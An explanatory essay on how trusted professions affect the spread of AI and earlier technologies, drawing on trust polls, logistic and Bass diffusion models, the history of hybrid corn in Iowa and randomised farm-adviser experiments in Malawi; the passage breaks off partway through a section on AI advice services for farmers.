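# How Trusted Professions Affect the Speed of AI Adoption in Medicine, Schools, Farming and Law

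## Gatekeepers, trust and the measurement of adoption

Diffusion is the spread of a new technology through a population. American rural sociologists did much of the early work on it, by asking farmers and their wives how they had come to use a new fertiliser or buy a deep freezer. *The Diffusion Process* (Bohlen and Beal, 1957) summarised 35 of these studies. Most farm families first heard of a new practice through radio, newspapers or magazines. When deciding whether to adopt it, they relied most on neighbours and friends, then on government advisers, and least on salesmen. The more complicated the practice, the more they turned to the government advisers. Bohlen and Beal thought that people making a decision look for a source they consider objective, and that farmers suspected salesmen of promoting ideas mainly to sell something.

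Artificial intelligence (AI) can now reach people by a similar route. Software can draft a clinic letter or explain fractions to a ten-year-old, and a doctor or teacher may well be the person who introduces it to a patient or parent, or warns them against it. Medicine and teaching are gatekeeper professions, meaning occupations whose approval, advice or signature clients commonly rely on before they use a service or product. Public trust in a profession does not by itself determine how fast AI spreads in its field, because some of the profession's power over a new tool has nothing to do with trust. Lawyers may therefore be able to speed up or hold back AI even though the public trusts them much less than doctors.

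### What a profession controls

Professionals act as users when they adopt a tool for their own work, as when a family doctor uses software to write up consultation notes. They act as recommenders when their advice or example leads clients or colleagues to adopt or refuse a tool, as when a teacher tells parents which reading app is worth using. They act as authorisers when law, licensing or payment rules require their approval before anyone can provide a service. British and American pharmacists, for instance, generally cannot dispense antibiotics until a licensed prescriber has signed for them.

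Clients sometimes bypass the professional and get the service directly. For example, a tenant might ask a chatbot, instead of a lawyer, how much notice a landlord must give.

A profession can speed AI adoption in one role and block it in another. A doctor may look things up in OpenEvidence, an AI reference tool for clinicians, between appointments and still oppose any law that would let software renew a prescription without a doctor's signature. A teacher may plan lessons with a chatbot and forbid pupils from using it to write essays. Reports that doctors are embracing AI and that doctors are blocking it can therefore both be accurate, and a forecaster has to check which role each one describes. Blocking can also increase AI use where the profession can't see or correct it. If the professional's approval is slow or expensive, some clients will give up on the approved service and ask a chatbot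 instead.

### How far the public trusts each profession

Trust should matter most in the recommender role, since people follow advice only from advisers they trust. Two polling companies, Gallup and Ipsos, regularly measure trust in professions. The American figures below come mainly from Gallup's *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings*, a report on a December 2025 poll, and the British ones from Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2025* (2025). Ipsos (2026) provides the latest average across 31 countries. Figures for lawyers are harder to find. Gallup described their latest American rating only as modestly negative on balance, so the exact figure comes from the previous year's poll, in Gallup's *December Wave*, and the international one from a 32-country survey by Ipsos (2024). Foust, a journalist at the Christian news site Crosswalk, reported the 2025 figure for high school teachers.

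| Profession | United States: high or very high honesty and ethics | Britain: trusted to tell the truth | International average: trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 75% | 92% | – |
| Doctors | 57% | 85% | 58% |
| Teachers | 50% (high school); 61% (grade school, 2024) | 82% | 53% |
| Lawyers | 17% (2024) | – | 31% (2024) |

The figures are hard to compare across columns. Gallup uses a five-grade scale, from very high to very low, and 47% of Americans rated lawyers "average", the middle grade. British respondents said only whether they generally trust a profession to tell the truth. American nurses are probably trusted almost as much as British ones, despite the gap between 75% and 92%. The order within each column is safer to use. Nurses rank first wherever pollsters asked about them, and lawyers rank far below the rest. Doctors and teachers are close together, and their order depends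 on the kind of teacher. American doctors rate above high school teachers, but in Gallup's 2024 poll grade school teachers rated higher than doctors, at 61% to 53%.

Trust in a profession also changes over time. The share of people rating American doctors highly fell from 77% in 2020, during the Covid pandemic, to 53% in 2024. The rise to 57% in 2025 may be noise, since each poll has a margin of error of four points. Ratings of high school teachers are at a record low. Trust also differs by party. Gallup found Democrats 40 points more likely than Republicans to rate high school teachers highly, compared with a gap of 16 points for doctors. A teacher's opinion of an AI tutor will therefore probably influence some households more than others.

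A profession's role as authoriser does not depend on the public's good opinion. The rating of American doctors fell by 24 points between 2020 and 2024, but patients still needed a prescription for antibiotics. Lawyers have never scored above 22% in Gallup's polls since 2008, yet licensing rules still limit who may represent a client in court.

Low ratings do not keep people away from a source of information. Only 6% of Britons trust social media influencers to tell the truth, according to Ipsos (2025), yet 15% get news from influencers every day. People use things they say they distrust when those things are free and easy to reach. Ipsos asked about AI chatbots for the first time in 2026 and found that 23% of people consider them trustworthy and 40% untrustworthy. Doctors are rated trustworthy by 58%, but that does not mean they could easily talk patients out of using a chatbot. The polls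 also cover only honesty, with no question about whether anyone would follow a doctor's or a teacher's advice on software.

### The S-curve and how to measure its speed

Judging whether a profession slowed AI adoption requires a measure of speed. The share of a population that has adopted something usually follows an S-curve over time, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. Bohlen and Beal drew this curve for farm practices, with hybrid corn as their running example, and pointed out that its scale varies. One practice might take 15 years to spread and another five, and some might only ever suit 30% of people.

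That last possibility affects the usual measure of adoption speed, the 10–90 time, which is the number of years adoption takes to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. If 60% of teachers will eventually have a marking tool, the 10–90 time runs from when 6% of teachers have it to when 54% do.

The logistic function is the simplest formula with the right shape:

F(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(s − m)))

Here F is the share of the final level that adoption has reached at time s, m is the date at which it reaches half, and k sets the steepness. F equals 10% when k(s − m) is −ln 9, and 90% when it is +ln 9. The time between those two dates is therefore 2 ln 9 / k, or ln 81 / k, which gives

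k = ln(81) / (10–90 time)

If adoption follows a logistic curve and takes ten years to rise from 10% to 90%, the growth constant k is ln 81 divided by 10, or about 0.44 per year. Adoption grows fastest at the midpoint, at a rate of k/4, or about 11 percentage points a year. The same curve takes about five and a half years to rise from 1% to 10%, so a technology can have low adoption for years and still be on schedule.

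The logistic curve traces a path and gives no reason for it. The marketing scholar Frank Bass published a model in 1969 that does. In the Bass model, the chance that someone who has not yet adopted does so in a given year is

p + qF

where p is outside influence, such as advertising and news reports, and q is imitation, the pull of people who have already adopted. Sociologists call the same pull social contagion. New adoptions in a year are this chance multiplied by the share of people still left, (p + qF)(1 − F). They rise while imitation builds up and fall once few non-adopters remain. If q is larger than p, the peak comes at

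ln(q/p) / (p + q)

years after launch. With p at zero the formula for new adoptions becomes that of the logistic curve, and k is simply q.

*A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 applications of such models from 15 articles, and forecasters usually quote its averages as p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. The illustrative example below uses those averages for a tool that professionals neither promote nor discourage, then supposes that distrustful professionals halve q by discouraging clients and colleagues from copying one another. Nobody has measured that halving.

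| Illustrative Bass model, p = 0.03 | q = 0.38 | q = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| New adoptions peak after | 6.2 years | 8.4 years |
| Growth at the peak, share of final level per year | 11% | 6% |
| Share of final level after 3 years | 15% | 11% |
| Share of final level after 10 years | 81% | 52% |
| 10–90 time | 9.5 years | 16.4 years |

The professionals' distrust delays the peak by only about two years but lengthens the time from 10% to 90% adoption by seven. Most of the delay falls on the second half of the adoption curve, so reporting the delay at the peak understates the effect.

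A survey with a four-point margin of error could hardly distinguish the 15% and 11% in the year-three row, so data from the first three years could hardly show whether professionals were holding the tool back. Fitting the model formally does not solve this problem. The textbook chapter *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* shows the usual method, which is to regress sales on cumulative sales and work back to p, q and the size of the market. This means estimating three unknowns from a short and fairly smooth run of numbers. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* examined twelve innovations, along with simulated data, and found that the common least-squares estimates of p and q are biased and change systematically as later observations are added. There are too few data for a model this complex, so an estimate of q from the first years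 of an AI product should carry a wide margin of error.

A recommender who sets an example for colleagues affects q, while a professional association that issues a statement to everyone at once acts more like p. An authoriser can instead limit the final level of adoption. A rule that requires a signature on every case keeps the final level of unsigned service at zero, however much clients imitate one another, until the rule changes or clients go round it.

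### Trying, using and letting go

Each of these formulas needs a definition of "adopted", and AI surveys use at least three: having tried a tool, using it regularly, and letting it act alone. Reports often give a figure for one of these and draw conclusions about another.

In Bohlen and Beal's account of adoption in farming, a person passes through awareness, interest, evaluation and trial before adopting. Trial means small-scale experiment, while adoption means large-scale, continued use. *AI & Human Behaviour*, a guide from the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research consultancy, makes a similar distinction for AI at work. It separates shallow use, meaning occasional, low-stakes tasks such as summarising a text, from deep use, in which AI is built into an organisation's processes and applied to its core tasks, including decisions. The guide cites research from the Massachusetts Institute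 of Technology on more than 300 AI initiatives, which found that over 40% of organisations had piloted general-purpose language models and 5% had put embedded or task-specific ones into use. Either figure could be reported as an adoption rate, so the result depends heavily on which kind of use is counted.

Even with deep use, a person usually checks the result. In autonomous service, AI serves the client without a professional approving each case beforehand. This requires permission as well as willingness, so where the law demands a signature, autonomous service can stay at zero even if every doctor in the country uses AI daily. Trial, deep use and autonomous service can follow separate S-curves, with different starting dates and ceilings. A curve fitted to the share of doctors who have tried an AI tool therefore can't predict when AI will prescribe by itself, however well p and q are estimated.

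### Credit and blame

Even when the definitions are settled, slow adoption in a field where the profession opposed the tool doesn't show that the opposition caused the delay. Adoption also depends on how well the tool performs, what it costs, who pays for it and how hard the maker markets it, and any of these can produce the same curve. If the price falls steadily, total purchases will follow an S-curve even if no buyer influences another, and a Bass model fitted to the sales data would show a large imitation effect.

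The farm studies contain many examples of such causes. Bohlen and Beal found that cheap practices, and those with quick returns, spread fastest. One farmer tested a new weedkiller by buying a 69-cent can and trying it on his wife's flower garden. Farmers could not test a new milking parlour that way, and they thought about parlours for much longer. In over 90% of the cases studied, satisfaction with the practice was the most important factor in continued use. Product design can also affect use without any professional involved. In an online experiment by the Behavioural Insights Team, participants had to find answers on British government webpages. When a chatbot filled a whole page, 53% of them sent it a message, against 31% and 26% when it sat in a small box in the corner.

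A product's performance causes the most confusion in measuring a profession's influence, because it can affect both adoption and the profession's stance. If radiologists reject a scanner program because it misses tumours, hospitals may be slow to buy it for the same reason, and the radiologists' opposition may have had no effect. Doctors' praise can likewise appear to increase sales of a product that was about to sell well anyway.

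Studies that deliberately try to change people's minds give better evidence, though they have limits too. The Behavioural Insights Team's guide describes a pilot in hospital emergency departments that added prompts to an AI decision tool, including figures on how colleagues were using it. Adoption rose from 21% to 39%, a large increase that fits the idea that professionals copy one another. But the pilot introduced the prompts together, so the 18-point rise can't all be attributed to the comparison with colleagues. A South Korean study that the guide also cites found that encouragement from supervisors raised workers' intention to adopt, which is not the same as adopting.

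The most convincing evidence would come from randomly assigning some clients to hear a professional's advice and others not to. Where this is impossible, the next best evidence comes from comparing places that have the same tool at the same price under different rules, or one place before and after its rule changed. Without such a comparison, we can only guess whether a profession's hostility slowed adoption in its field.

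## Hybrid corn in Iowa in the 1930s

Hybrid corn is one of the best-documented cases of a new technology spreading through farming. Iowa farmers planted it on less than 1% of their corn land in 1933 and on nearly all of it ten years later, and no other state changed over as fast. Publicly paid farm advisers recommended the seed, but farmers could buy it from door-to-door salesmen and plant it without the advisers' approval. How much credit the advisers deserve depends on why the seed spread so quickly, which researchers have debated since the 1940s.

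### Seed that farmers had to buy every year

Corn pollen travels on the wind, so each kernel on an ear can have a different male parent. Farmers improved this open-pollinated corn by picking their best ears at harvest and planting the kernels the next spring.

To make hybrid corn seed, a breeder first creates inbred lines by fertilising corn plants with their own pollen for four or more years and discarding the poor ones. Inbred plants are weak and yield little, but crossing two unrelated lines restores their vigour, and some of the hybrids yield more than the original corn. George Shull and Edward East, working separately, had found this by 1908. The seed was too expensive to sell because the inbred plants that bore it produced so little. In 1918 Donald Jones, at the Connecticut experiment station, proposed crossing two hybrids with each other. Hybrid parents bear plenty of seed, and their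 offspring still yield more than ordinary corn.

Hybrid corn's yield gain lasted one season. If a farmer planted kernels from his own hybrid crop, inbreeding lowered the yield, so he had to buy new seed every year. According to the economic historian Richard Sutch, many farmers disliked this because they were proud of their skill in choosing seed, which hybrids made useless. Hybrid seed was also expensive. *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption of Hybrid Corn* (Sutch, 2008) gives a price of $52 a bushel in 1924 and about $6 during the Depression, when ordinary corn sold for as little as 32 cents.

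### Who promoted the seed

The most energetic promoter was Henry A. Wallace, who edited *Wallaces' Farmer*, a magazine widely read by corn and hog farmers. He bred hybrids himself, and in 1926 he founded a company to sell them, which became Pioneer Hi-Bred. Its salesmen went from farm to farm offering free seed for half of a farmer's corn land. The farmer planted the rest with his usual corn, and at harvest the company took half of the extra yield from the hybrid. It usually made this offer to only one farmer on each lane, hoping that the neighbours would notice the result.

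Public employees promoted hybrids too. Iowa State College's agricultural experiment station bred and tested them, and the college's extension service passed research on to farmers through county extension agents, who were publicly paid advisers. In 1906, long before hybrids went on sale, extension staff were collecting seed samples from farmers in Story County and growing them on the county farm to see which yielded most.

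In 1920 Wallace persuaded the state agronomist to start the Iowa Corn Yield Tests. Corn was usually judged by the look of the ear, and Wallace wanted to judge it by bushels per acre. A volunteer farmer in each of 12 districts grew the competing varieties in adjacent fields, cultivated them the same way and reported the yields to the station. Wallace's entries failed to beat the best open-pollinated corn in 1921, 1922 and 1923, then won the gold medal in 1924. His early failures are some evidence that the tests were honest.

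In 1933 Wallace became Secretary of Agriculture. His department published a yearbook of advice, which members of Congress distributed widely to farmers, and he devoted the 1936 edition to plant and animal breeding. The article on corn was headlined "Yield Advances up to 35 Percent over Open-Pollinated Varieties". Wallace still had a financial interest in his seed company, so farmers who saw the department as a neutral adviser were getting advice from an agency whose head stood to profit from seed sales.

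### What farmers remembered

In 1941 Bryce Ryan, a sociologist at Iowa State, obtained funding to study how hybrid corn had spread. His assistant, Neal Gross, had the job of interviewing 300 farmers in Scranton and Grand Junction, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*. The farmers looked back over more than a decade and said when they had first planted hybrids and what had influenced them.

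Ryan and Gross, in *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, date the end of the experimental stage to about 1927 and practically universal use to a little over ten years later. The number of new adopters each year followed a bell-shaped curve, so the running total followed an S-curve. Some farmers adopted the seed at least ten years before others.

Individual farmers also took a long time to decide. The Iowa State College Agricultural Extension Service (1955) gave seven years as the average time between an Iowa farmer's first hearing of hybrid corn and adopting it. Farmers spent part of this time on small trials, perhaps with a single bushel of seed in the first year. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), the economist Zvi Griliches used Ryan's data to show that almost no farmer planted all his corn land with hybrids at first, and that only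 those who started very late began with a larger share. These late adopters had probably already seen several harvests in other people's fields.

Farmers most often first heard of hybrid corn from salesmen, but neighbours had the most influence on their decision to plant it. The extension service ranked first at neither stage. Salesmen played a larger part here than in most of the farm studies that Bohlen and Beal summarised, where farmers usually first heard of new practices through radio and print. Even so, hearing about the seed from a salesman was seldom enough to persuade farmers to plant it. Bohlen and Beal described farmers' distrust of salesmen, and the extension service's 1955 report noted that farmers found commercial information too general.

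County agents may still have influenced the neighbours. The same report found that early adopters tended to depend on agricultural agencies when weighing a new idea, while most other farmers looked to people nearby. Some of those people were opinion leaders, whose choices others in the group tend to copy. In one community nobody would join a programme against brucellosis, a cattle disease, until one man was convinced, and then everyone joined. An agent who convinced that man would have changed the whole community's practice, though few of its farmers would have named the agent as the reason.

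Based on these findings, the extension service tried to persuade the most innovative farmers first and expected the rest to follow. *The Somewhat Flawed Theoretical Foundation of the Extension Service* (2003), an article in the service's professional journal, describes how staff were learning this approach by the 1950s. Critics later objected that it directed public help to larger and richer farmers, who could best afford to experiment.

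### Profit and the speed of adoption

Ryan and Gross studied why some farmers adopted hybrid corn before others, while Griliches (1957), in his doctoral thesis, *Hybrid Corn*, asked why some regions did. He fitted a logistic curve to the percentage of corn land planted with hybrids each year in each of 31 states and 132 smaller districts. He then described adoption in each place by a start date (when it reached 10% of its ceiling), a slope and a ceiling. He found the ceiling by trying values until the data formed a straight line on logistic graph paper, then estimated the slope by regression.

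His slope is the growth constant k of the logistic curve, so the 10–90 time in the last column is ln 81 / k.

| State | Start date | Slope per year | Ceiling (share of corn land) | 10–90 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 years |
| Indiana | 1937 | 0.91 | 100% | 4.8 years |
| Kansas | 1940 | 0.45 | 94% | 9.8 years |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 78% | 8.0 years |
| Alabama | 1948 | 0.51 | 80% | 8.6 years |

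Alabama farmers started planting hybrid corn twelve years after Iowa farmers, but they had no good hybrids to plant before the mid-1940s. A hybrid suits a particular length of growing season, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region. Seed companies entered the areas with the densest corn fields first, because they could sell more seed there at less cost. Executives told Griliches that market size was one of their main considerations.

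Griliches explained the slope by how much a farmer stood to gain. Hybrids raised yields by roughly the same percentage everywhere, so land that already yielded well gained more bushels per acre, and a farm with more acres of corn gained more in total. Across the 132 districts he estimated

log(slope) = constant + 0.57 log(yield before hybrids) + 0.44 log(corn acres per farm)

after adjusting the slopes for differences in ceiling. The equation accounted for 69% of the variation. If one district had twice the yield of another and farms of the same size, its slope was about 48% steeper. Profit also helped to explain the ceilings. In the dry west of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, hybrids levelled off at 30 to 60% of corn land, because on the poorer fields they did not pay.

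The logistic curves may fit better than they should because government statisticians had instructions to use a growth curve to adjust figures they doubted, although Griliches read their correspondence and thought this had made little difference. A larger problem is that he had no data on promotion by extension agencies or seed companies, and he acknowledged that promotion could affect the slope. Salesmen sold almost 90% of the seed in the Corn Belt by calling on farmers, while farmers in the South had to go to a store. Promotion was therefore heaviest where corn was most profitable, so salesmen may account for some of the effect that Griliches attributed to profit.

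Rural sociologists disputed that profit was the main influence on adoption. Brandner and Straus pointed out in 1959 that farmers took up hybrid sorghum very quickly where they already grew hybrid corn, which suggests that familiarity speeds adoption. In 1961 Havens and Rogers argued that people who had adopted were the major influence on people who had not.

Griliches had answered earlier work of this kind in his 1960 article. He agreed that education, personality and status help determine who adopts first, but he believed that these differences mostly cancel out over large areas, so profit explains why one region adopts faster than another. Adding an index of living standards to his comparison of states did not improve the explanation. He conceded that poor people and poor corn land go together in the United States, so the data can hardly separate their effects.

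The two sides were mostly explaining different things. Farmers in Scranton and Grand Junction had similar soil and could buy the same seed, so the ten-year gap between the first and last adopters must have had causes besides profit. Farmers had neighbours in every state, so neighbours' influence alone cannot explain why adoption took four years in Iowa and nearly nine in Alabama. Imitation and profit can also work together. Griliches himself argued that farmers notice a large improvement sooner than a small one, and a neighbour with a visibly better crop is easier to copy.

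### The yield tests and the droughts

Griliches assumed that hybrids had yielded 15 to 20% more than open-pollinated corn from the start. Sutch checked this against the Iowa Corn Yield Tests and found an average advantage of 9.3% for 1926 to 1933, and of only 7% in the district where adoption began. None of Griliches's sources for the higher figure had measured the advantage in the first half of the 1930s.

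Sutch then asked whether a 9% gain in yield was enough to pay for the seed. The average Iowa farm yielded 38 bushels an acre, so a typical farmer could expect to gain less than four bushels, and a first-rate one perhaps six. Seed cost $6 a bushel, or about $3 an acre on Sutch's assumption that a bushel planted two acres. With corn at 32 cents, a farmer needed about nine extra bushels an acre to cover that cost. On these figures, the early adopters were losing money unless the company shared the cost, and Sutch attributed their decision to the salesmen's offers and Wallace's official campaign.

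This calculation depends heavily on how densely farmers planted. A bushel of seed corn holds roughly 80,000 kernels, and Corn Belt farmers in the 1930s planted only about 12,000 per acre, so a bushel probably covered nearly seven acres, compared with about two in a modern field. The table shows the recalculated extra yield needed to pay for seed at $6 a bushel.

| Price of corn per bushel | Extra bushels per acre needed if seed covers 2 acres | If seed covers 6.7 acres |
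|---|---|---|
| 32 cents | 9.4 | 2.8 |
| 50 cents | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| 80 cents | 3.8 | 1.1 |

At the thinner sowing rate, hybrid seed roughly paid for itself on a typical Iowa farm even with corn at 32 cents, and a good farmer made money on it. Corn was at that price only in 1931 and 1932, before many farmers were planting hybrids. Sutch is probably right that the early profits were smaller than Griliches thought, but farmers do not seem to have lost money on hybrids. A small gain is hard to see in a single harvest, which would help explain why farmers ran trials for years and companies gave seed away.

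Sutch also thought that drought had been decisive in getting farmers to adopt hybrids. In both 1934 and 1936, farmers in Iowa and across the country abandoned 30 to 40% of their corn acreage as not worth harvesting. Hybrids had their largest relative advantage in bad years. Edward May, who ran a seed company, recalled that in many parts of Iowa in 1936 they yielded about twice as much as the other corn on the same farm. In 1937 the hybrid share of corn land rose by 21 percentage points in Iowa and 22 in Illinois.

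The jump is less striking on a curve as steep as Iowa's. Griliches's fitted curve rises by about 17 points between 1936 and 1937 without accounting for the weather, though he fitted it to data that include the jump. In *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress*, Meyers and Rhode matched Griliches's archived records to historical weather data and found that hybrids tolerated heat better than open-pollinated corn in Iowa between 1928 and 1942, but not in other states. News from Iowa may have led Illinois farmers to switch, but better performance in the heat on their own farms probably did not.

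The evidence for Wallace's influence as Secretary is weaker still. The leading Iowa district had already passed 10% adoption in 1935, before the yearbook on breeding appeared. Sutch acknowledges that it would be hard to separate the yearbook's effect on adoption in 1936 from the drought's. The yearbook went out nationwide that year, so there is no obvious comparison group of similar farmers who missed it. Profit remains the best-supported explanation for differences between regions, and the drought probably sped up adoption in Iowa. Official promotion may have helped, but nobody has measured by how much.

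### What the advisers contributed

More farmers first heard of hybrid corn from salesmen than from advisers. The advisers' part in persuading farmers is harder to judge. A neighbour's advice carried weight partly because farmers trusted him, but also because his field was a trial on similar soil, in the same weather, that anyone could inspect. The company's free-seed offer also relied on farmers seeing the results locally. An equally trusted doctor or teacher may therefore not have the same effect when clients cannot see the results for themselves.

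Public experts made a clearer difference through breeding and testing. In the Corn Belt, experiment stations exchanged inbred lines freely with private breeders. The Minnesota and Wisconsin stations began early and contributed far more than their states' corn crops would suggest, and hybrids spread faster to the north than to the south. One Florida district was ahead of all its neighbours because of a single breeder at the state's experiment station. This help mainly affected when adoption began. Griliches tried and failed to measure it across all states using research spending and the number of lines released, so the evidence consists of individual cases.

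Public bodies could also delay the start. Some stations kept their inbred lines for favoured local producers, and some states used their police powers to keep out large out-of-state seed companies. Griliches thought these restrictions harmed farmers. They are the closest parallel in this history to an authoriser role, and they did not depend on whether farmers trusted the officials.

The yield tests became more useful as the market grew. Five producers entered hybrids in Iowa's sixth district in 1935, and 50 in 1941. A farmer could hardly try 50 companies' seed himself, and each salesman had a reason to praise his own. The tests let farmers compare seed without relying on salesmen, and they let Sutch check the official claims seventy years later.

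Interviews are a poor way to measure this kind of help. A farmer asked in 1941 what had persuaded him in 1934 would probably name the neighbour whose corn he had admired, and might never have known that the neighbour had talked to the county agent or read the station's results. He might also misremember the year or name only one of several influences. The interviews missed people who had given up farming by 1941. Ryan and Gross also had no similar community without an extension service to compare, so their interviews cannot show how fast hybrid corn would have spread without that service. Researchers have since tested farm advisers in randomised experiments in other countries.

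## Who farmers listen to: field experiments in Malawi and AI advice today

Malawi's agriculture ministry, like Iowa's extension service, pays advisers, called extension workers, to teach farmers new methods, but it has far too few of them. In 2009, 56% of the posts were vacant and the average extension worker was responsible for about 2,450 households, according to *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi* by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials on poverty. To share the work, the ministry had begun asking extension workers to train one "lead farmer" in each village, who would then teach the others.

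### Three kinds of messenger

*Communicating with Farmers through Social Networks* (BenYishay and Mobarak, 2013) compared lead farmers with two alternatives in an experiment across 168 villages. Each village learned whichever of two methods suited its district. Pit planting means sowing maize in shallow pits that hold moisture, instead of on the usual ridges. Chinese composting turns crop waste into fertiliser. Only about 12% of farmers had heard of pit planting, and 85% of those who did not use it gave lack of information as their main reason, so a good messenger had the potential to make a big difference.

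In 25 villages, the extension worker alone taught the farmers. In 50, the extension worker trained a lead farmer, typically an early adopter whom the village regarded as a leader. In 45, the extension worker trained five peer farmers, whom a village meeting had nominated from different social groups, such as elders or church members, to represent the average farmer. The remaining 48 villages had no messenger and served as a comparison.

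Half of the messengers of each kind, chosen at random, could also earn a reward based on results among the other farmers. In the first year, the village's average score on a test about the method had to rise by 20 percentage points. In the second year, the share of farmers using the method had to rise by 20 points. The rewards for each village totaled about $80, so five peer farmers shared what a single lead farmer could earn.

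| Messenger who could earn a reward | Reward | Rise in use of pit planting | Rise in use of composting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension worker | Bicycle | None | 12.6 points |
| Lead farmer | Large bag of fertiliser | 7 points | 27.5 points |
| Five peer farmers | Package of legume seeds each | 14 points | 39.1 points |

J-PAL reports these gains relative to the comparison villages, where almost nobody planted in pits. Without rewards, adoption stayed low no matter who promoted the method. Unrewarded peer farmers did not make the effort to learn it, so they had little to teach. When peer farmers were offered a reward, their test scores rose by 20 points and matched the lead farmers'. The share who held at least one demonstration or training session rose from 39.1% to 81.2%. Extension workers did no more when they could earn a bicycle.

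Farmers were most persuaded by peers whose farms were about the same size as theirs or who belonged to the same groups, such as a church. In the published version of the research, *Social learning and incentives for experimentation and communication*, Benyishay and Mobarak (2019) likewise concluded that farmers were most convinced by people who shared their group identity or farmed in similar conditions.

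Villages with peer farmers had five people promoting the methods, while villages with a lead farmer had one, so the number of people may explain part of the gap. Half of the 25 villages with extension workers had rewards, and each village learned only one method, so the finding that rewarded extension workers achieved nothing with pit planting probably rests on six or seven villages. I would not put much weight on the exact zero, though the ranking was the same for both methods.

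### Choosing the first two farmers

In *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021) asked the narrower question of whom extension workers should train. In each of 200 Malawian villages, workers taught pit planting to two farmers, who were to pass it on. The researchers had already asked most households whom they consulted about farming. The researchers then varied how the two farmers were chosen, using each method in 50 villages.

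The choice of which farmers to train matters most when a farmer needs to hear from at least two informed contacts before acting, which economists call complex contagion. Two trained farmers with no friends in common may then persuade nobody. In simple contagion, one informed contact is enough, so information eventually travels through almost any village and its starting point hardly matters.

Beaman and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary village of eight farmers, two of whom receive training. If one contact is enough, 70% of the possible trained pairs spread the information to everyone within two rounds of conversation. If farmers need two contacts, even the best pairs reach only three of the other six farmers before the information stops spreading, and 40% of pairs reach nobody.

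A farmer might need two contacts because learning a method takes time and asking about it can mean admitting ignorance, so she will ask only if the answers could change her mind. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that pits would be profitable on her land, and would dig them only if the chance were above 60%. If each neighbour's opinion is right 70% of the time, then by Bayes' rule one favourable opinion raises her estimate to 50%, and a second, independent one raises it to 70%. If she has only one informed neighbour, she has no reason to ask, because his opinion could not persuade her to dig. She needs more informed contacts when the expected gain is smaller or the opinions are less reliable. In this model, the contacts have to understand the method but need not have adopted it.

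The table gives the results for the third year, when the researchers had data from 141 of the villages.

| The two farmers who received training | Villages where another farmer planted in pits | Share of other farmers planting in pits |
|---|---|---|
| The extension worker's own choice | 54% | 7.5% |
| Two well-connected farmers with contacts in common | 85% | 11% |
| One well-connected farmer and one on the edge of the network | 73% | 8% |
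| Two farmers living close together | 73% | 9% |

The first column is stronger evidence than the second, where the gap between 7.5% and 11% could be due to chance. When extension workers chose, the method failed to spread at all in 45% of villages, although surveyors interviewed only about 30 households in each and may have missed one or two adopters. The researchers' simulations predict that 85% of those villages would have had some adoption by the second year if one contact had been enough, but only 42% did.

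The extension workers chose reasonably well by ordinary standards. The two farmers they picked had about 13 and 10 farming contacts, against 17 and 13 for the best-connected pairs, and took up pit planting at the same rate as trained farmers elsewhere. But they were less well placed to reach the same people twice.

Individual farmers' answers support this explanation, but less strongly. In the first year, farmers connected to both trained farmers were 8 points more likely to have heard of pit planting than farmers connected to neither, while a connection to only one made almost no difference. In the second year, two connections raised adoption by 3.9 points and one raised it by 1.2, but the difference between them is not statistically significant. By the third year the gap had nearly disappeared. There is fairly good evidence that farmers learn from two contacts what they don't learn from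 one, and weaker evidence that they need two before they adopt.

### Professions with more training and more power

The Malawi experiments suggest that official standing alone persuades fewer farmers than a messenger who farms as they do and has a reason to make an effort. Extension workers were still useful because they trained every lead farmer and peer farmer, so the peers extended the profession's reach without replacing it. A worker with 2,450 households to cover may also have failed for lack of time rather than lack of authority.

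Similarity probably matters less in medicine, where a neighbour's recovery is weak evidence that a drug will suit someone else. In the example above, an adviser whose opinion is right 90% of the time would raise the farmer's estimate from 30% to 79% in one conversation, more than two neighbours could. A doctor who has treated hundreds of similar patients may be that reliable. In one Czech experiment, telling people how many doctors trusted the Covid vaccines was enough to raise vaccination.

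The extension workers also had no legal power. A Malawian farmer could dig pits without anyone's signature, so the experiments cover only people who recommend a practice, not professionals who must authorise it.

The finding about effort may be the one that applies best to AI advice. Unrewarded peer farmers had their neighbours' respect and still did very little. A doctor who has ten minutes per patient and isn't paid to explain an AI tool may also say nothing about it, however much patients trust her. Paying her to recommend it could backfire, because a bonus from a software company, unlike a ministry's modest reward of seeds, would make her look rather like the salesmen whom farmers distrusted in Bohlen and Beal's studies.

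### AI advice by text message and chatbot

Software can advise far more farmers than a ministry's staff can visit. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) reports more than 750 farmers per extension agent in India and more than 1,000 in Kenya. But most of the published figures on AI advisers measure whether farmers use them, not whether farmers follow their advice.

Farmers in the largest programme did not have to make that first decision, because they received the advice without downloading anything or talking to anybody. In 2025 the Indian agriculture ministry, working with the University of Chicago's Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative, sent AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers in 13 states, up to four weeks ahead. The University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian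 farmers adapt to climate change* describes how the researchers compared forecasting models and blended the best two, from Google and the European weather centre, with India's rainfall records. In the Bass model's terms, this is almost entirely outside influence.

The evidence that the forecasts changed what farmers did is weaker. PxD's *Scaling farmers' access to accurate, timely, and relevant weather forecasts* describes a 2024 pilot in which the ministry texted 9.45 million farmers. PxD, a non-profit that designed the messages, surveyed some of them by phone, and 90% said the information was useful for planting decisions. But people tend to be polite about a free service, and a farmer can find a forecast useful because it confirms what he already planned. An earlier experiment in the state of Telangana provides better evidence. Farmers who received a monsoon forecast a month ahead adjusted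 their spending on planting to fit it and made substantial savings. That supports the value of an early forecast, but it does not show how many of the 38 million acted on a text message.

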